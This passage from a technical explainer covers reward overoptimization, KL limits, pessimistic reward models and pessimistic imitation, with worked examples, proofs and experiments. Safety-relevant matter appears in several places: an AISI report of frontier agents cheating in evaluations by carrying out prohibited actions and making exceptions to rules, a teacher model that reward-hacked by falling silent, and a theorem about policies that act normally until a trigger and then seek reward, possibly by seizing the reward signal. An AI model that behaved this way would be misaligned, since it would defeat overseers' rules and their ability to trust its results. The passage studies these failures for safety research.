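With ε = 0.1, this shortfall is 0.1 for a coefficient of 16 and 0.25 for a coefficient of 100. The proof allows true quality to take any value, so if quality is measured from 0 to 1, the formula can't be taken literally at high coefficients. At a coefficient of 10,000, it gives a shortfall of 2.5, which is larger than the whole scale.

A small example shows why a cleverer algorithm doesn't help. A reward model scores every answer 0.5, which is correct except for one kind of answer that the base policy gives 4 percent of the time. Answers of that kind are either all worth 1 or all worth 0. In both cases the root-mean-square error is √(0.04 × 0.5²) = 0.1, and always giving that kind of answer has a coefficient of 25. The scores are identical in the two cases, so the algorithm has to behave identically. If it gives that kind of answer more than half the time, it loses more than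 0.25 when the answer is worthless, and if less than half the time, it loses more than 0.25 when the answer is perfect. Huang and colleagues' proof has the same structure, in that an algorithm risks choosing bad answers if it strays from the base policy and missing good ones if it stays close.

The evaluator's errors can lower the ceiling even when the limit on behavior permits the best answer. In the four-answer example, a hard limit with a coefficient of 1,000 permits the excellent answer, but the worst-case shortfall is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only if the reward model's root-mean-square error is under 0.013.

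### Why more draws eventually hurt

Best-of-n runs into two opposing problems. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues' limit on its shortfall, for quality between 0 and 1, is

C/n + √n × ε

The C/n part reflects the chance that none of the draws is as good as the target policy's answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The other part reflects the reward model's errors. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient can be as high as n, and by the inequality above its average error can reach √n × ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.2 at n = 4 and 1, the whole scale, at n = 100. In some cases the loss does grow at about this rate, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof.

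Even the best choice of n leaves a shortfall. In the worst cases, the shortfall shrinks only with the two-thirds power of the reward model's error ε, so cutting the error to an eighth cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The general lower bound would permit a cut to an eighth. Developers also can't see which n is best, because the predicted score keeps rising past it, and the best n may differ for every question.

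Long tasks make scarce judgments go even less far. An overseer may record only whether an agent's whole attempt succeeded, without judging each step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how well a system can learn from n recorded attempts of H steps, each with a single score for the sum of its steps. With a stricter coverage coefficient C, based on the worst ratio at any step, the shortfall of their method grows as

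H² × √(C/n)

No method can improve on how the shortfall depends on H, the number of steps in the task, and n, the number of attempts, so doubling the length of the task requires 16 times as many attempts for the same shortfall. If an attempt counts only when every step succeeds, some cases need on the order of 2ᴴ attempts, or about a billion for 30 steps, even with good coverage of each step. A developer who can judge individual steps needs fewer attempts.

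### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Pessimism means scoring or permitting behavior by the worst case consistent with the data. Huang and colleagues apply it to the choice among sampled answers by penalizing poor coverage directly. Their method seeks the policy with the highest value of

average score − β × (C − 1)/2

where C is the new policy's own coverage coefficient and β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity (C − 1)/2 is a chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the base policy that punishes large amplification much more heavily than KL divergence does. The best policy has a simple form:

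new(y) = base(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

An answer's weight is the multiplier on its base probability, and answers that score below the cutoff λ get no weight. Above the cutoff, weights grow linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as they do under a KL penalty. This limits how much weight an overrated answer can gain.

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the λ that makes the average weight of these answers equal 1, so that the new probabilities add up correctly.
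3. Go through a batch of N draws one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible. This is rejection sampling.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base policy. (In the experiments, the fallback was best-of-n.)

In the example with slick answers, β = 0.02 gives λ = 0.51. Good answers get a weight of about 10, excellent ones 20, and slick ones 25. The system gives slick answers 2.5 percent of the time, and its answers average 0.69 in true quality. More draws don't change either figure, whereas the average under best-of-n falls to 0.30 at n = 1,000.

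With a well-chosen β, the method's shortfall is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound. The right β depends on C and ε, and developers may know neither. The method does let developers set caution separately from computing, because β controls caution and, once N is large enough, increasing N further can't push performance below the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with several language models as base policies and four reward models. The table lists the reward models from smallest to largest and shows, for two of the base policies, the change in accuracy relative to the base policy with 8,192 draws.

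| Reward model | Mistral-7B, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| GEMMA-RM | +25.4% | +22.5% | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| LLAMA-RM | +57.3% | +58.3% | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| ARMO-RM | +53.2% | +63.7% | +12.4% | +13.1% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made both systems worse than their base policies, and pessimism prevented that. With the strongest, pessimism reduced Mistral-7B's improvement by about ten points. The comparison also favors pessimism somewhat, because the researchers reported results for the best β they tried but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws, though fewer might have worked better. They expected the two methods to perform similarly on problems like these, where an answer is either right or wrong, and suggested that grading the reasoning as well could reveal a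 larger difference.

### Pessimism during training

Developers can also build the caution into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called PET in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They start with an ordinary reward model and use it to choose answers by best-of-n sampling. They then adjust the reward model to score those answers lower relative to a reference policy's answers, while still requiring it to predict the overseers' recorded judgments. Repeating this many times removes high scores that the judgments don't support. Finally, they train a policy on the adjusted scores.

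In the test of PET, a small language model with 1 billion parameters summarized online posts. Another language model compared its summaries with ones that people had written.

| Training method | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 7.2% wins | 40.8% wins |
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 40.2% wins | 36.0% wins |
| Best-of-64 | 32.0% wins | 39.2% wins |

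Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe overoptimization and the pessimistic one did not. But the ordinary model with a KL penalty did almost as well as PET without one, so PET's main benefit on this task was reaching about the same quality without the penalty. PET had a clearer advantage in writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

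The unpenalized PET policy had a KL divergence of 114, compared with 9.2 for the penalized policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Any limit of a few nats would have ruled out the PET policy. Xu and colleagues conclude that KL penalties exclude good policies merely because they are far from the data. Their theoretical guarantee is narrower than this result. It applies only to best-of-n policies, compares them only with others that the judged data covers, and assumes that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right.

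### What pessimism gives up

Pessimism treats excellent and slick answers alike when both are rare and both score well. In the example, β = 0.02 limits excellent answers to 2 percent of replies even though the reward model scores them correctly. If there were no slick answers, the same setting would still yield an average quality of only 0.70, while best-of-1,000 would reach 0.83. Pessimism would then lower average quality by 0.13 to protect against an error that doesn't occur.

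Combining safeguards can cause this loss of capability twice. In the summary experiment, the pessimistic reward model did worse with a KL penalty than without one. Huang and colleagues say their own method may be "overly conservative" when a reward model already underrates good answers. On one GSM8K problem they examined closely, the best reward model gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-n with enough draws would always get that problem right.

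### How far reward models generalize

The lower bound describes a worst case in which the reward model's errors fall where they do the most damage. Real reward models learn features that apply to many answers, such as whether each step of a calculation follows from the last, so they may score a rare answer accurately because it shares those features with common ones. The GSM8K results support this, since the two stronger reward models overrated few enough wrong answers that best-of-n greatly improved accuracy even with 8,192 draws.

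PET's coverage coefficient accounts for generalization. It compares a reward model's error on a new policy's replies with its error on the judged ones. A policy can therefore have good coverage even if it writes replies that the base policy almost never would, as long as reward models that are right about the judged replies are also right about the new ones. This may explain how a policy with a divergence of 114 could write good summaries, although the experiment didn't test this.

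*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design to measure generalization to new prompts. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts absent from their training. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached on these prompts kept rising with the number of comparisons, M, roughly in line with √(ln M). The trend held when noise flipped about a third of the labels.

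They also added the amount of data to the earlier limit of σ × √(2 KL) on what selection can gain, which explains why the returns diminish. With K as the KL divergence allowed,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of judged answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't be worth more than knowing the best of the relevant ones. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. It also suggests how to set a KL limit: allow about ln(pM) nats, since a larger budget can't bring more real improvement.

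The theory assumes that judged answers tell us nothing about the quality of unjudged ones. But the gold model had judged none of the test replies before the proxies ranked them, so the gains must have come from the generalization that the theory leaves out. The formula fits the shape of the results well, but that doesn't confirm its explanation of them. A curve in ln M fitted the smallest proxies' results almost equally well.

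This is good evidence that reward models carry over to new questions, but weaker evidence that they carry over to new kinds of behavior. The test replies came from the same language model as the training replies, and Aouad and colleagues found each peak by consulting the gold score, which a developer wouldn't have. A reward model can be reliable on most unfamiliar answers and still overrate a few, and further optimization selects for those few.

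The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AI agents also tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations run by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them. These cases show that a capable system may pursue success in ways its overseers have ruled out, though they don't measure errors in any reward model.

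AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower limits because its automated monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that even a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because they may find methods that are harder to detect.

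## When the limit is itself learned from data

Like the reward model, the base policy is usually learned. It is trained to imitate humans, so keeping a new policy close to it prevents bad behavior only as far as the imitation is accurate. Developers can record what careful humans do, but a KL limit requires the probability that those humans would take a particular action, which nobody can look up. Cohen and colleagues show that using a good imitation's probabilities instead can remove much of the protection.

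### Close to the imitation, far from the original

Their simplest example has two possible actions. Suppose one is harmless and the other harmful, and the trusted policy never takes the harmful one. The base policy imitates the trusted policy almost perfectly but gives the harmful action a probability of 0.005. A new policy then copies the base policy exactly.

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
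| Trusted policy from base policy | 0.005 nats |
| New policy from base policy | 0 nats |
| New policy from trusted policy | infinite |

The last figure is infinite for any harmful probability above zero, however small. Ordinary distances don't behave this way, since two towns that are each a mile from a third can't be more than two miles apart.

The new policy can also take the harmful action more often than it would by copying. It can do so about 30 percent of the time under a limit of one nat, and every time under a limit of 5.3 nats.

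Imitation training leaves these small probabilities in place because it barely penalizes them. A language model is trained to give high probability to what people wrote, so its loss rises sharply if it nearly rules out something they did write. Giving a probability of 0.005 to something they never write adds only about 0.005 nats. Training therefore makes KL(trusted ‖ base) small, while safety depends on KL(new ‖ trusted).

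More examples help in familiar situations, but slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an action absent from n past choices. After a million harmless choices, a policy that always took the harmful action would diverge from this estimate by 13.8 nats. Doubling the number of examples raises that divergence by only 0.7 nats. In situations without precedent, the examples may help even less.

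### Why a careful imitator leaves room for reward-seeking

Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian reasoning that treats every computer program as a hypothesis, in this case about how the trusted humans choose their actions. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler programs start with more weight. The imitator predicts by taking a weighted average over all the programs, and it shifts weight toward those that have predicted well.

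1. Choose an event that has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the system's clock reaching the year 2040.
2. Take any program that might describe the humans. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event and seeks the highest possible reward afterward.
3. The second program needs extra instructions to recognize the event, calculate the reward and search for a plan. If these take Δ bits, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.
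4. Before the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio between their weights.
5. When the event happens, programs of the second kind together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking plan gives it.

Taking logarithms gives

KL(reward-seeking plan ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2

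The published theorem has a slightly looser bound, but its proof yields this one. The bound doesn't depend on how the humans actually behave. Even if they would never behave this way, the imitator would still have to allow for the possibility. It assigns reward-seeking a large share of the probability because the instruction to find whatever earns the most reward is short, even when the resulting plan is elaborate.

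The extra instructions include a number that sets when the search's plan is good enough. Cohen and colleagues concede that the length of this number is hard to interpret, but it should usually be modest. Stating the number to within 1 percent takes about 7 bits for precision, plus roughly 50 bits for its order of magnitude if the record of past behavior contains a trillion bits of information.

The budget in the theorem covers the system's whole lifetime. Suppose Δ is 300 bits, which corresponds to 208 nats. A developer might allow only 10 or 20 nats for one conversation, but an allowance of 0.01 nats per token reaches 208 nats after about 21,000 tokens. Imitating the base policy uses none of the budget, so a policy can also behave normally until the event and then use the whole budget at once.

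The theorem shows that the limit permits such a policy, but training might not find it. The result is also alarming only where near-maximal reward is a bad sign, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. Ordinary sampling from the imitator would seldom produce such behavior. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that a system trained only to imitate humans would threaten human extinction. The danger here comes from adding an optimizer that searches for whatever the imitator doesn't rule out.

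Changing the measure of closeness doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance, a common alternative, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets a policy move 1 percent of its probability to an action that the trusted policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A KL limit would at least exclude any action that a perfect copy never takes.

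### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound either. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest one in a baby's second month.

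Simple new events run out extremely slowly, because the passage of time keeps producing them. Step 10,000,000 of a system's life is unprecedented whatever the system has already seen, and a program can describe it as "10 to the power of 7". After a trillion steps, the next power of ten is 10 to the power of 13, and writing 13 in binary takes only one more bit than writing 7. By this measure, a million times as much experience raises the safe level of complexity by 0.7 nats. Some later events have even shorter descriptions relative to how far away they are. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

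This conclusion depends on the imitator giving real weight to the possibility that humans will change their behavior at step 10,000,000. An ideally open-minded reasoner must do this, but a neural network may not. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite error in simulated robot control. Its neural imitators became more certain in situations far from the demonstrations, where their guesses were poor. For the bell-curve policies common in robotics, the KL penalty for a given departure is inversely proportional to the imitator's variance, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes the penalty about 100 times larger. The new policy therefore stayed near bad guesses, and learning was slow and unstable.

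Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural imitator with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, and the robots performed significantly better. So a learned limit can be too tight as well as too loose. Well-calibrated uncertainty corrects the excess tightness by giving the new policy more freedom in unfamiliar situations, which are also where the danger lies according to the theorem.

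### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test the idea on a language model, Cohen and colleagues set up conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. Reinforcement learning adjusted the teacher's probabilities. A small sentiment model rated each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings over a 256-token conversation.

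The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They instead built a policy that limited the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had earned much less reward.

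With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which count as neutral and score 0.5. Empty turns use so few tokens that many fit in one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but the teacher used almost its whole budget moving in that direction.

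As in the proof, the teacher incurred most of the penalty at the start. Mixtral assigned low probability to the first blank turns, but after several of them it assigned high probability to another, so continuing added almost nothing to the penalty.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each teacher won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
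|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The margins of error are between two and five percentage points, so the pattern is clear. More optimization produced a worse and simpler teacher.

The researchers also retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average per-token divergence from the base model. Even so, the proportion of empty replies was about the same with a budget of 10 nats and higher with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence, since the per-token average can be low despite a permanent change.

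They also argue that the silent teacher is further from real human behavior than from Mixtral. A divergence of ten nats is enough to turn a behavior that occurs once in 22,000 times into one that always occurs. They guess that fewer than one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student's worries with repeated silence, though nobody measured this. Mixtral's broad training data probably includes blank worksheets and damaged transcripts, so repeated silence may be less rare there than among teachers.

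The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer finding a simple behavior that the base policy permits too readily, then continuing it with little further penalty. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behavior is simple *because* it is optimal, since silence would be simple under any reward. Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The design also can't separate the effect of the faulty reward from the effect of learning the limit from data. Some overoptimization might have occurred even under a limit based on teachers' real behavior, but testing that would require the probabilities of that behavior, which developers lack.

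### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The remedy is an imitator that errs only on the side of caution. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does, provided its list of plausible models includes the right one. When those models disagree, it turns to a mentor, an overseer who shows it what to do in the present situation. At each step it does the following.

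1. Rank the possible models of the mentor by how much weight the evidence gives them.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Add up these lowest probabilities. With whatever probability is left over, ask the mentor to choose.

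Suppose that four models remain, α is 0.05, and the system can reply to a message, wait or delete it.

| Model | Weight | Reply | Wait | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 0.300 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.099 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| D | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 66.4% | 32.5% | 1.1% |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 60% | 25% | 0% |

Model D fails the test in step 2, so the pessimistic imitator excludes it. The remaining 15 percent is the chance of asking for help. The ordinary average gives deletion a probability of 1.1 percent, which an optimizer could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, because two plausible models assign zero probability to the mentor doing it.

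The proof that this restores the KL limit is short. If the trusted policy is among the kept models, then for every action y

pessimistic(y) ≤ trusted(y)

so that

ln[ new(y) / pessimistic(y) ] ≥ ln[ new(y) / trusted(y) ]

Averaging both sides over the new policy's actions gives

KL(new ‖ pessimistic) ≥ KL(new ‖ trusted)

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted policy. If the trusted policy never takes an action, a new policy with finite divergence never takes it on its own. The KL limit still has its usual weaknesses, including that it allows rare behavior to be amplified, but imitation errors no longer add to them.

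The trusted policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. To be 99 percent sure of this, developers must set α no higher than a hundredth of w.

### How often it asks for help

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer. If h is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

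expected sum of h³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum of cubes can be finite even if the system never stops making requests, as long as the requests become rarer over time. If h fell as one over the square root of the number of steps taken, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the system would make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps. In general, the expected number of requests in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), so a thousand times as many steps leads to at most on the order of a hundred times as many requests.

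However, the constant is very large. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The bound on requests therefore exceeds the number of steps for about the first 5 × 10¹⁹ steps, and is not useful until then. Because α has to shrink along with w, halving w makes the bound about 16 times larger. The researchers call this dependence a weakness and suspect that a better proof could reduce it.

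The results in a toy example were far better than the bound. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients, deciding at random on four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants particular probabilities for these features and quits if the record of recommendations makes some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the one they want. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the mentor. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4 percent of those steps. The true mentor was always among its models, which real developers can't count on.

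Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, raised a serious objection to Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post announcing the design. In his example, there are N equally weighted models and N decisions, and only one model is right. At most decisions, a single wrong model disagrees with the others, which predict the correct action. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the right model disagrees. The imitator can't tell which disagreement is the one that matters, so it has to request help every time. The number of requests therefore grows as 1/w, where w is the weight of the right model, and Christiano thought that w for a realistic model of a human might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

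Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* with a rule that needs fewer requests when choosing between two actions. It assumes that all the dangerous models together have a starting weight of at most ε. The system acts without asking only if every surviving model supports the same action, or if one action leads the other by more than ε in total weight, which is more than the dangerous models alone could account for. At first, each request eliminates about half of the remaining weight, so the total number of requests is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/w. With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.0001, that is around 20 requests instead of 10,000.

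Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for humans who always act the same way in the same situation, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen replied that the hard case is unrealistic, because most wrong models would soon mispredict something ordinary and be ruled out. The dispute depends on how much weight a learner gives to models that imitate humans faithfully and then betray them, and neither side had a way to measure that weight.

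### What the caution costs

Pessimism restricts rare behavior most, because rare behavior has the least data and plausible models disagree about it most. In the four-answer example, always giving the excellent answer requires a budget of 6.9 nats. If one plausible model makes that answer ten times rarer, the required budget rises to at least 9.2 nats. If one gives it a probability of zero, no budget is large enough, and the system could give the excellent answer only when the mentor did.

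Small disagreements also accumulate. If the lowest probabilities add up to 99 percent at every token, the chance of finishing a 500-token reply without asking for help is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

In an extreme case, the lowest probabilities could all be zero, leaving no permitted action. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act. They suggest scoring unfinished tasks as zero, so that the optimizer acts whenever its budget allows, and having humans available when it declines. They acknowledge that a continuing need for human help may be a significant drawback.

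They describe the result as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The system could exceed its mentors by doing regularly what they do only on their best days, but the best performance may require actions they would never take. That it would exceed them at all is an informal expectation, not a proven result. Cohen and Hutter (2020) introduced the technique of taking the worst case over plausible models in their paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They prove that their agent at least matches its mentor in the long run and expect it to do modestly better.

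A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results well beyond the behavior they know, and could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps toward it. If so, a limit based on human behavior gives up gains that a limit based on judgments of results might keep.

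The method also assumes that one of the candidate models matches the mentor exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is unrealistic in many settings and offer no general way to estimate w, which developers need in order to choose α.

### Versions that can run

Considering every possible program is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues left open how to approximate their imitator. Where catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend the obvious substitute of a handful of separately trained models, unless there is a strong argument that those models cover every important hypothesis.

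The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* can run on such a group. In its strictest setting, with a single try, it applies the pessimistic imitator's rule to whole answers. Its probability of returning a given answer equals the lowest probability that any model in the group assigns to that answer, and it abstains the rest of the time.

Allowing R tries makes abstention less common but can make an answer up to R times as likely. If the lowest probabilities add up to 1 percent, the system answers 1 percent of the time with one try and 63 percent with 100. But with 100 tries, a policy within a given KL limit of this sampler may be up to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, further from the trusted policy. Under the strictest setting, the system also abstains whenever a single faulty model rules out everything the others propose. Even harmless language models may overlap very little, so refusals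 could be frequent.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. When every candidate has failed, one version still returns one of them with probability one half. This makes the system more useful but can let through an answer that a trustworthy model ruled out, which the lowest-probability rule is meant to prevent.

Neither algorithm helps if the models share a mistake. Several language models trained on similar text might all overestimate how often teachers say nothing, and even the lowest estimate would then be too high.

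Another approach builds the caution into the optimizer. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that expects high rewards from familiar behavior, treats anything new as risking a huge loss, and hands control to a mentor when its predicted reward falls too low. This agent isn't computable either, but they suggest that developers might approximate it with neural networks. They cite PET, the pessimistic reward model, as a sign that such training is possible. They acknowledge that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If an outcome requires superhuman skill that no mentor has, the agent can't achieve it.

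## Whether training can take a model beyond its data

A system can outperform all its mentors while doing only things that at least one of them would do. People make different mistakes, so a system that imitates many people at once can avoid most of those mistakes.

### Imitation that outperforms the people imitated

Suppose many chess players of similar strength face the same position. Each has a 40 percent chance of playing the best move and a 10 percent chance of playing each of six worse ones. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. Developers can improve on this by lowering the sampling temperature, τ, which changes the probabilities so that

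new(y) is proportional to base(y)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5 the best move's probability rises to 73 percent, and near τ = 0 the model plays it every time. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Their errors are spread over six moves, so the best move gets more votes than any single error. But if 45 percent of the players made the same mistake, the model would make that mistake every time near τ = 0.

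In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that at τ = 1 an imitator can't beat the best of its teachers, because its average score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature it can beat them all, even if each teacher knows only part of the subject. For example, two teachers might answer a set of questions with ten possible answers each. Each teacher is always right on a different half of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so each scores 55 percent. On every question, the right answer then has 55 percent of the combined probability and each wrong answer has 5 percent, so the low-temperature model scores 100 percent.

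In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each model saw only games by players below a chosen rating. The models never saw a board or the rules, and they lost if they failed five times to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not outperform the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the moves in its training games varying less from player to player, which left fewer scattered errors to cancel out.

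The gains came mostly from a few critical positions. Stockfish, a standard chess engine, estimated that the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

Even this modest kind of improvement can exceed a KL limit. In the example above, always playing the best move makes that move only 2.5 times as likely and adds 0.9 nats of divergence. Over 38 such moves, about the length of the games the researchers analyzed, the total is 35 nats. A limit of 20 nats per game would therefore rule out a policy that does only what its teachers do most often.

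### New wholes from familiar steps

Canceling errors can't produce anything that no teacher has shown, but combining familiar steps can. A thousand steps make 10¹⁵ different sequences of five, so a billion recorded sequences would cover only one in a million. AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, largely by arranging known techniques in new ways.

Every step has to be right, so a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently, completes M steps with probability p^M. For a policy that always completes 50 steps, the last column below gives the KL divergence from this model.

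| Success at each step | Success at 5 steps | Success at 50 steps | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 7 in 10²⁷ | 60 nats |
| 70% | 17% | 2 in 100 million | 18 nats |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 5.3 nats |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.5 nats |

Long tasks therefore require no more than a few nats when the base policy is reliable at each step, but they exceed any reasonable limit when it is weak at each step.

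Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether training models on single steps is enough for them to solve problems that combine those steps. They invented four algebraic systems, including one based on the turns of a Rubik's cube, so that models could not have memorized the answers. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The trained models solved 22.6 percent of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, where solving a problem means getting it right at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60 percent. The success rate on a whole problem tracked the product of the success rates on its steps. Some models, however, got worse at operations they had already mastered.

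Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability. In practice it is one, because a user who makes a few attempts would see a problem go from unsolvable to routine. But a model that fails all 128 attempts may still have a small chance of solving the problem. A model that succeeds 0.24 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The original models may therefore have already had some chance of producing many of these solutions.

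### The crossover at many attempts

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes existing ones more frequent. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try many times. If p is its chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then

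pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is large, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem. The base model solves the easy one 50 percent of the time and the hard one 2 percent of the time, while the trained model solves the easy one 95 percent of the time and the hard one 0.1 percent of the time.

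| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, using the same prompts and sampling settings. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from grade-school problems to a competition for strong high-school students. They also tested programming and questions about images.

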